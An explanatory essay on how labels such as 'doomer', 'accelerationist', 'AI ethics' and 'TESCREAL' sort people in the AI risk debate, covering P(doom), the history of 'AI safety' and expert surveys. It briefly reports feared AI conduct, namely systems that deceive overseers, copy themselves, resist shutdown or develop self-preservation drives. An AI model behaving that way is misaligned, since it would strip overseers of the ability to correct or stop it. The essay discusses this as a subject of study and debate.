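# How Factional Labels Shape the Debate over AI Risk

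## The AI risk dispute and the names its sides are given

The AI risk dispute is over whether artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and what companies and governments should do about it. It involves researchers, executives, investors, politicians and a growing share of the public. Commentators sort them into doomers, boosters, accelerationists, skeptics and others. These names are factional labels because they assign people to sides, and newcomers often encounter them before they hear the arguments.

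Specialists had argued about AI risk for about two decades before it drew wide public attention in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system's goals to match what people want), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within a week, news organisations were publishing guides to the people involved.

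### The questions in dispute

People on the same "side" often disagree, because the dispute contains at least five questions.

1. How capable will AI become, and when? Many in the industry expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as able as a person across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think AI will change the world in the way electricity did, as a "normal technology". Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, treats their view as a standard point of comparison for the others.

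2. Could AI escape human control? The fear is of a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown, perhaps after AI has begun to improve AI faster than anyone can follow. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has spent years calling such warnings overblown.

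3. How do present harms compare with future ones? Faulty facial recognition and disinformation hurt people now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that executives' talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. It is possible to worry about both, of course, and the quarrel is largely over attention and money.

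4. Should development slow down? Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted to pace too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban. The investor Marc Andreessen opposes regulation altogether.

5. Are the companies' warnings sincere? Many readers took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Against that, Axios points out that influential figures in AI had voiced the same fear for years. One of them, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, left Google in 2023 with a warning about the technology. Motive does not settle the matter in any case, as a company can profit from a warning that happens to be true.

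People who agree on one question about AI risk can disagree on another. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) agreed with every observation and most of the concerns in Amodei's essay on pacing, but still felt "in strong opposition" to it. Researchers in AI ethics and people in AI safety both tend to favour regulation, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes the ethics researchers as often dismissing AGI as science fiction or a scam.

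### The main labels

A "doomer" is someone who takes AI-caused catastrophe seriously or thinks it likely. People who scoff at that worry use the word most, generally as a put-down, and few of their targets call themselves doomers. The word also suggests pessimism about technology in general, but AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer from a group that works on AI risk, notes that many people given the label are optimistic about progress except when it comes to AI.

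Most of them prefer the name "AI safety", meaning work on preventing harm from AI, and often more narrowly on catastrophic harm from advanced systems. Two related names, "rationalists" and "effective altruists", refer to communities rather than a field. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a website that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog, and try to think clearly and avoid cognitive biases. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Their movement initially focused on global poverty, but by 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century. Members of both communities chose their names and mostly accept them, though critics sometimes use them disparagingly. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, refers to "the radical effective altruism movement".

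An "accelerationist" wants AI developed faster. Some people proudly use the word for themselves, especially adherents of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which took shape on Twitter in late 2022. Journalists stretch the term to cover investors and officials who merely oppose regulation. "Booster" is an even looser term that outsiders use for anyone who promotes AI and plays down its dangers, and hardly anyone adopts it. Accelerationists use "decel", short for "decelerationist", to mock people who want to slow down, and those people rarely accept the label.

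"AI ethics" is work on AI's social harms, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, mostly in systems already in use. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until 2020, is a leading figure. Researchers use the name for their field, but outsiders also use it for a camp opposed to AI safety, and some of those researchers might not see themselves that way. "Skeptic" has the least fixed meaning of the labels. Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, claims it for people who think current AI is harming the public. It would equally fit an academic who doubts that AGI is near, or LeCun, who doubts the danger.

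### Three claims under one word

"Doomer" covers at least three claims about how likely catastrophe is. The weakest is that catastrophe is plausible enough to justify some effort to prevent it. Holding this view takes little conviction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined a new safety institute's advisory panel because he was unsure how worried to be. With more than eight billion people alive, if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. On this reading, the heads of the largest AI companies are doomers, since Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority.

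A stronger claim is that catastrophe is probable. AISafety.info attributes this view to Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect humanity to fail but think it should try anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) attributes the strongest of the three claims to Yudkowsky and Soares, describing them as regarding superintelligence as "an almost certain doom". Their prediction is conditional, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear. They would not campaign for a ban if they believed that nothing could help. In arguments about climate change, "doomer" often refers to people who do believe that, but AISafety.info calls such fatalism uncommon in arguments about AI.

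The three claims need different rebuttals. One believable account of how things could go well is enough to weaken the claim of near certainty, but not the claim of plausibility. To rebut the plausibility claim, a critic has to show that the risk is too small to bother with. Everyday use makes the label even less clear by adding a policy position to the forecast, as when KPBS (2025) carried a report that some "AI Doomers" wanted to "hit the brakes".

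### P(doom), and why the same number can support different policies

Some participants try to avoid the vagueness by stating their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The number expresses how strongly they believe this will happen. As AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, someone who says 20% is not claiming that doom has followed in a fifth of past cases, or that a formal model produced the number. The statement resembles offering odds of four to one against a team that has never played its opponent before.

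A numerical estimate can reveal differences that ordinary words hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when asked about p(doom). Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25%, which includes Khan's figure, but the press calls Amodei a doomer.

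The figures are less comparable than they look. Hubinger gave a 10% chance that all humans would die within ten years. Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance, with no time limit, that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to AISafety.info's summary of criticisms by the writer Isaac King, some people count only disasters from misaligned AI, while others include deliberate misuse by humans. People also interpret the same number differently. Axios observes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, whereas an airline passenger given the same odds of a crash would get off the plane.

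The figures are also hard to check in the usual way. The standard remedy for vague forecasting, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock developed, is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is a poor test of a forecast that everybody will die, since nobody would be left to score it. Tetlock now takes part in a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, including some that would leave survivors to check the predictions. Those forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimates differ widely from Hubinger's, even allowing for the different events.

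Two people who agreed on the same event and the same odds could still want opposite things. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year, while each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. (Jones chose the risk figures for illustration.) Continuing to use AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. Here that ratio is 10. Jones puts the value of a year of life for an average American today at about 6 years of consumption, so continuing is worthwhile at first. How long it stays worthwhile depends on how fast that value rises as people grow richer.

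If additional wealth keeps much of its appeal (logarithmic utility), the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 40), about 33%. If wealth loses its appeal faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the value of a year is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4%. Two people who agree on the yearly danger can therefore accept a 33% or a 4% risk of extinction because they differ about how quickly additional wealth loses its appeal. If the yearly danger were 2%, the ratio would fall to 5, below the present value of life, and both would stop at once.

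They may also differ over whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people now alive, who have on average about 40 years left, and supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give them 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* is below about 97%. So a person with a p(doom) of 90% should prefer building superintelligence now to never building it. (In Bostrom's fuller model, waiting is often better where delay would make superintelligence safer, though usually for a few years at most.) Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent could want an indefinite halt with a p(doom) of 5%. Either person could be called a "doomer", the first for the forecast and the second for the policy.

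### Chosen names, imposed names, and names for claims

A self-chosen label, like "effective altruist" or "e/acc", is evidence of how a group wants to appear, and it may flatter the group. An imposed label comes from other people, often opponents, and is evidence mainly about the person using it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and that Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Neither phrase shows which of the three claims its targets hold.

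Every camp sometimes chooses names that favour its own side. Internet of Bugs gives the author's own side the respectable name "Skeptics" and calls another group "Cheerleaders". Schneier and Sanders call the people they agree with "reformers" and the people they criticise "doomsayers".

Naming a claim is also different from naming a person. "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2036" is a claim. Critics can bring evidence against it, and someone who holds it can abandon it without changing their identity. "Doomer" is a label for a person, which stays with them when their estimate changes and ties them to the reputation of everyone else called a doomer. King argues that P(doom), which should express a claim, now works as a label for people, because professing a high figure marks the speaker as a member of a particular social group.

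### How journalists divide the field

Guides to the dispute published in September 2026 divide it into different camps. The news agency AFP named three in an article that eNCA published as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). It counts Amodei, Hinton and Yudkowsky among the doomers, and Andreessen, Sacks, LeCun and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the accelerationists. It places the large companies OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle. On the same day, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) presented the dispute as two-sided, with Amodei against Huang.

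The AFP guide sorts people mainly by how fast they want AI to develop, so it has no camp for AI ethics, which objects to what AI does at any speed. In 2023, Schneier and Sanders sorted people by the kind of harm they fear and gave AI ethics a central place. Their other two groups were doomsayers and "warriors", who speak of national security and competition with China. They had no separate group for accelerationists. Justen sorts by shared beliefs, friendships and funding, and has a longer list that separates e/acc from the "Tech Right" around the White House. Justen also warns that a person's tribe is a poor guide to their exact beliefs. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun identified another group, the "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power.

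The label Amodei gets depends on who applies it. AFP considers him the best representative of the doomers inside the industry. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who fears dying in an AI catastrophe before the age of 65, classed a recent paper by Amodei and one by Bostrom as arguments for accelerationism.

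## How the labels were coined and how their meanings changed

Most of these labels are recent. "E/acc" dates from 2022 and "TESCREAL", an acronym that critics apply to much of the AI world, from 2023. "AI safety" is older, but people have widened and narrowed its meaning several times since 2015. The definition in use often determined who was funded, hired or listened to. Sociologists of science have studied how people draw such boundaries for decades.

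### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, under which a theory is not scientific if no observation could refute it. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice, when a grant or a place in the curriculum depends on it, and called this practice "boundary-work". Scientists pick out certain characteristics of science (its methods, its values, the people who do it) and use them to describe science to the public in a way that excludes a rival.

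Gieryn found three purposes. One is to expand into territory that another profession holds. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted public money and university places for science, did this against both the clergy and the engineers. Another is monopoly, which Gieryn later called "expulsion", where scientists use words such as "pseudo" or "amateur" to define competitors in their own field as outsiders. The last is to protect autonomy by blaming people outside science for unwelcome results. For example, in 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, resisting controls on publication, argued that the Soviet Union got American military technology from equipment sales and espionage, and very little from open scientific communication.

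The quarrel over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh is Gieryn's example of expulsion. Phrenologists held that the brain is made up of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull show how strong each faculty is. The public accepted their local champion, George Combe, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies accused the phrenologists of putting a religious and political mission ahead of the search for knowledge. They called the theory too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced evidence against Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The critics also insisted that only trained experts could judge the matter, whereas Combe told audiences to observe nature for themselves.

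Combe also claimed the label "science" for phrenology, and compared the resistance to it with the resistance to Galileo. Edinburgh University still denied him its chair of Logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and he could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiologists adopted some phrenological ideas but excluded the phrenologists.

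Gieryn warns against reading all this as cynicism. Tyndall called science practical and empirical when he contrasted it with religion, and pure and theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering. All of these descriptions were true, and he chose among them. A boundary can also be in the right place even if the people who draw it benefit from it. Phrenology was wrong, for example, even though anatomists stood to gain from expelling it.

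Gieryn expected the same style of argument in disputes between scientific specialties and schools of thought. The AI risk debate is partly such a dispute, although some of the people drawing boundaries in it are investors, officials and anonymous posters.

### "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

Commentators often describe safety and ethics as two halves of a field that broke apart. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected that history in a 2023 essay, *Talking about a "Schism" Is Ahistorical*, on the ground that the two had never been one community. A witness from the other camp agrees. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by one of the founding research directors of the UK government's AI institute, recalls that people used to divide the subject into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. They filed AI ethics under the first heading, next to keeping self-driving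 cars from crashing, even though the fields were almost entirely separate. Ethics research had grown out of work on fairness, accountability and transparency, and much of the safety research out of fears about superintelligence. (Later studies of who cites and writes with whom found the two groups still largely apart.)

In 2023, two separate fields became public opponents. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and others about the harms of large language models. Nine days later Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors published a reply. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking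 synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought that fearmongering about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. The harms they considered real were exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They traced the letter's priorities to what they called the dangerous ideology of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

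In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei signed. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks.

The letter cited the ethics researchers' findings in support of its warnings, but the researchers rejected this use of their work. They shared several of the letter's demands, so policy alone does not explain their objection. They distinguished documented harms from speculation, much as Tyndall had distinguished observable facts from metaphysics. The safety side could reply that a danger from future systems has to be argued for before it can be documented. Which side had the better argument depends on how likely the danger is, and distinguishing documented harms from speculation cannot settle that question.

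The British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models and called an international AI Safety Summit for November 2023. This was another reason why some people concerned with social harms tried to claim the word "safety" for themselves. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) collects several examples. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote in *Science* that making advanced AI safe also means dealing with risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition and listed harms ranging from car crashes to poor labour practices in AI's supply chain.

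In Gieryn's terms this was expansion, and it largely succeeded. The summit's discussion paper listed societal harms, including bias and disruption to labour markets, alongside misuse and loss of control. But John Tasioulas, who directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

### From "safety" to "alignment" and back

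According to the insider's account in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the stretching began much earlier, with the people worried about extinction. They adopted "AI safety" around 2015, which the essay interprets as an effort to make their concern respectable by placing it beside ordinary engineering. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can finish faster that way. The paper says that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

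The broader name attracted researchers who had no particular interest in extinction. When the essay's author joined the UK institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, identified as an AI safety researcher but not as an "existential safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had popularised the narrower phrase to counter this dilution, which had seemed useful a few years earlier.

Another alternative was "AI alignment", which people at first used only for superintelligent systems. In a 2021 PhD thesis, the same author noted that "alignment" had become more popular than "safety" for technical work on existential risk, and was more specific to it. But the meaning of "alignment" broadened too. In January 2022, OpenAI described how it had "aligned" its language models by training them to follow users' instructions, a use that any chatbot maker could adopt. Eventually a researcher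 told the essay's author that they did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

Yudkowsky and others jokingly used "AI notkilleveryoneism" online for work on preventing AI from killing everyone, after they felt that "AI safety" and "AI alignment" had come to mean other things. The term is hard to confuse with research on offensive language. Its awkwardness discourages companies from using it on product pages, but also makes it hard to put on a grant application.

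Fearnley and Habli borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that concepts of harm tend to expand over time. They can expand vertically, to cover milder cases, or horizontally, to cover new kinds of cases. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It expanded vertically when people applied it to unintentional or one-time acts, and horizontally when they applied it to adults at work and to messages online.

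Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, the discipline behind standards for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They think AI has expanded this concept in both directions. Horizontally, it now includes systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software and damage to democracy, as well as existential risk. Vertically, it now covers not only death and severe trauma but also harm to emotional wellbeing, such as the distress of a user who has grown dependent on a chatbot. They attribute this mainly to the technology, since AI can flatter users and spread propaganda and a power station's control system could not.

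In one history, AI safety began as a branch of engineering and extinction was added later, while in the other, the phrase began as a label for people worried about extinction and bias was added later. Each camp can therefore call the other the newcomer. Both histories are partly true, because an old engineering word became the name of a new research field.

Neither source is conclusive. The insider's essay is one participant's memory of other people's motives, though it is more believable because it admits something against the author's own side. Fearnley and Habli compare an industrial definition with recent statements about AI. They acknowledge in a note that they are comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as the past with the present. The comparison shows a difference in meaning, but it does not track one community's usage over time, so some of the apparent creep may only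 be different groups using the same word differently. Fearnley and Habli's treatment of extinction is also debatable, since the death of everyone is surely a harm to human health and so would seem to fit the old definition. They answer that existential risk includes more than death, such as the loss of humanity's power to shape its own future.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. A wider concept prompts developers to look for harms that engineers used to miss, and to specify which harms they claim to have reduced. It can also give the field too much to do. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency that works to prevent workplace injuries also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. A vague standard is also easier to abuse. Some researchers warn of "safetywashing", in which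 a company presents an ordinary improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety.

### "E/acc", "doomer" and "decel"

The earliest known reference to effective accelerationism is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published in May 2022. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that one of them, @BasedBeffJezos, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding a chip company.

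The "effective" in effective accelerationism (e/acc) comes from effective altruism, whose caution about AI e/acc's founders opposed. "Accelerationism" already referred to a current in philosophy associated with Nick Land, who wanted technology and capitalism to speed up until they transformed society. The critic Benjamin Noys had popularised the word around 2010 as a criticism. E/acc kept the enthusiasm for markets and machines but directed it towards a more optimistic goal, the flourishing of conscious life, whether human or artificial.

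Its founders also appealed to physics. They took Jeremy England's theory that life arises because it helps to increase entropy, and concluded from it that civilisation ought to use ever more energy and spread through the universe. This gave the movement some scientific authority, as Gieryn might have predicted. But even if England's theory of how life began is correct, it doesn't imply anything about what people should do now.

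People could adopt the label without having an opinion about entropy. Supporters added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan did in 2023. The loose label could unite physicists, libertarians and venture capitalists because they all opposed regulation of AI, in which some of them had invested. That December, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration".

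The e/acc movement excluded its opponents by calling them "doomers" and "decels". In the 2000s, "doomer" referred to people who expected oil to run out and civilisation to collapse, and in 2018 4chan users turned the doomer into a cartoon of a dejected young man in a black beanie. The word still suggests despair when it is applied to AI. "Decel" seems to have started within e/acc as the opposite of the movement's own name. It also rhymes with "incel", which makes it more effective as an insult.

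Both words sort people only by whether they want to go faster. They put an effective altruist who hopes AI will cure diseases once it is safe in the same group as a supporter of degrowth, who wants less production and consumption altogether. The group can also include an ethics researcher who wants rules on facial recognition. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, accelerationists think safety people and ethics people are the same and dislike both, while many ethics people think safety people are the same as accelerationists. TESCREAL is the most developed version of that second view.

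### TESCREAL

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym while writing a paper with Gebru, which the journal *First Monday* published in 2024. It stands for seven ideologies:

- transhumanism, which aims to re-engineer human beings with technology;
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s;
- singularitarianism, which expects technological change, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to outrun human comprehension;
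- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through space;
- rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres's argument, as Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it, can be set out in five premises and a conclusion.

1. The seven ideologies descend from eugenics. Its first wave, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, looked to genetic engineering. Transhumanism connects the two, because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it, and the other ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism.
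2. The old attitudes survive. Gebru and Torres point to a preoccupation with IQ and to racist statements by prominent figures.
3. The ideologies share a belief about how history ends. AGI will bring either utopia or extinction, and even those who warn of extinction think the prize is worth pursuing.
4. Their adherents and sympathisers are rich and powerful. Current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and this drives the race to build AGI, although not everyone in the race shares the beliefs.
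5. The race does harm now. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests of what it should and should not do. It also consumes vast resources, and talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they escape responsibility for their products.

The conclusion is that developers should give up on AGI and build systems with well-defined purposes. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, summarizes the historical part with the claim that the framework behind much of the pursuit of AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

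The most common objection is that this is guilt by association. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, argues that anyone can invent a set that contains their target along with several bad things, so the method could discredit anything. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with links to effective altruism, objects more specifically that Torres treats people who believe one of the seven ideas as if they believed the rest. An effective altruist may well accept the arguments about dangerous AI and reject transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had been grouped with cosmists although he had never met one.

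Torres had already argued for treating the seven together in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 article in Truthdig. The ideologies grew out of one another, their communities have always overlapped, and the same people often shaped several of them. Torres compares them to suburbs that have spread until no clear border is left. On this view, doomers and accelerationists are two wings of a single movement. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about the odds of disaster, but both look forward to a future that superintelligent machines would make possible.

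If that is right, the set is not arbitrary, and the objection in *Against TESCREALISM* is much weaker. Brennan grants part of the point. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they agree on, such as choosing leaders by vote. An outsider might similarly notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think the future will get very strange very quickly, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. "TESCREAL" can be a useful name for these background assumptions. Brennan objects when Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it.

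The Truthdig article defines "TESCREAList" in two ways, which makes it easy to extend claims about the core of the movement to people with looser ties. Near the beginning, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, which would mean at least four of the seven ideologies. Towards the end, it means anyone "linked to" more than one of them. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets and also thinks future generations matter would fit the second definition but not the first. What Gebru and Torres say about the core of the movement may be true of people who hold most of the seven ideologies, but the charge of guilt by association is fair when they or their readers apply it to everyone with two connections.

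The premises also differ in how much they support the conclusion. The fifth doesn't depend on the other four. An engineer who had never heard of Galton could agree that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, and the point would be just as strong if transhumanism had nothing objectionable in its history. The history explains, at most, why some people want AGI. Brennan similarly observes that the quarrel over priorities is mainly about facts, since whether people should worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether AI could wipe out humanity in 30 years.

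As boundary-work, TESCREAL resembles the Edinburgh anatomists' campaign against the phrenologists, whom they accused of serving a quasi-religious mission. Torres calls the bundle a secular religion, and Gebru and Torres deny that the race to build AGI is really science or engineering. They want to strip the AGI companies of their standing as authorities on safety, along with the funding and attention that go with it. But the anatomists could also point to Hamilton's evidence against Combe. The closest equivalent in the argument about AGI is the premise about testing.

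### Official names

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. An early document that Fearnley and Habli quote included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the matters relevant to safety. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change.

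That was mostly true. The institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The clearest loss was its work on bias. The renaming reversed part of the expansion that ethics researchers had won in 2023 but kept the concern with extinction, even though "security" sounds further from extinction than "safety" does.

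*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* argues that the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated safety with "wokeness", and that this led to some of the rebranding as "AI security". Three days before Kyle's announcement, the US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove that US politics was the reason. In June 2025 the United States took "safety" out of the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test companies' models under voluntary agreements, with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors.

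On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", but the order changed little else. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* that the legal definition of AI stayed the same, so existing laws cover the same systems as before.

The order's vocabulary made the argument about risk harder to follow. The ban on superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want would not affect most present-day software. But the order's definition of Super Intelligence already covers a program that sorts forms at a benefits office, so someone who learned the term from a federal agency could reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban that program too.

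## Whether the labels match what people believe

A factional label is useful to a newcomer if it helps them guess accurately what a person with that label thinks on other questions. This depends on how closely people's answers to different questions correlate. Researchers have tried to find out by surveying AI experts, having opponents argue for weeks, and analyzing interviews.

### Two labels for 32 sets of beliefs

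Five of the yes-or-no questions in the dispute are whether AI will outperform people at most intellectual work within 20 years, whether it could escape human control, whether its future harms deserve more attention than its present ones, whether development should slow down, and whether the companies' warnings are sincere. There are 32 possible combinations of answers, which a pair of labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" reduces to two groups.

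Suppose first that the five answers are independent, like coin tosses. If the label depends only on whether someone wants to slow down, people with the same label can still give any of 16 combinations of the other four answers, and a guess about any one of those answers is right half the time. If the label instead follows the majority of a person's five answers, it matches any particular answer 69% of the time, but only one person in 16 gives all five expected answers.

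A label is more informative when people's answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose everyone has an underlying leaning, worried or unworried, which the label records correctly, and answers each of the five questions in line with that leaning 90% of the time. The correlation between any two answers is then (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. All 32 combinations of answers are still possible, but 59% of people (0.9⁵) give answers that all point the same way, compared with 6% if answers were independent. If people follow their leaning only 75% of the time, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the share with fully consistent answers falls to 24%. Guessing from the label would still be right 75% of the time on any one question, but most people would depart from their label on at least one.

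So it is no objection to a label that its bearers disagree about many things. What matters is how strong the correlations are.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured such correlations among 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

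The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field then drew a network connecting statements whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25, and two clusters of belief appeared.

- People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner.
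- People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

This is roughly the division that the popular labels suggest, so the labels correspond to something. But the clusters are made up of statements rather than people, and the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly from relaxed to alarmed, with no gap between two camps. The ratings look more like a continuous range of opinion than two opposing groups. If half the experts had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2. The largest that Field found was 1.32, slightly less than if the answers had been spread evenly over all five options.

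Many experts also held beliefs from both clusters. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve a researcher's attention. But someone who heard only one of them could call the same person a doomer or a skeptic, depending on which one they heard.

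Field also asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these terms. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

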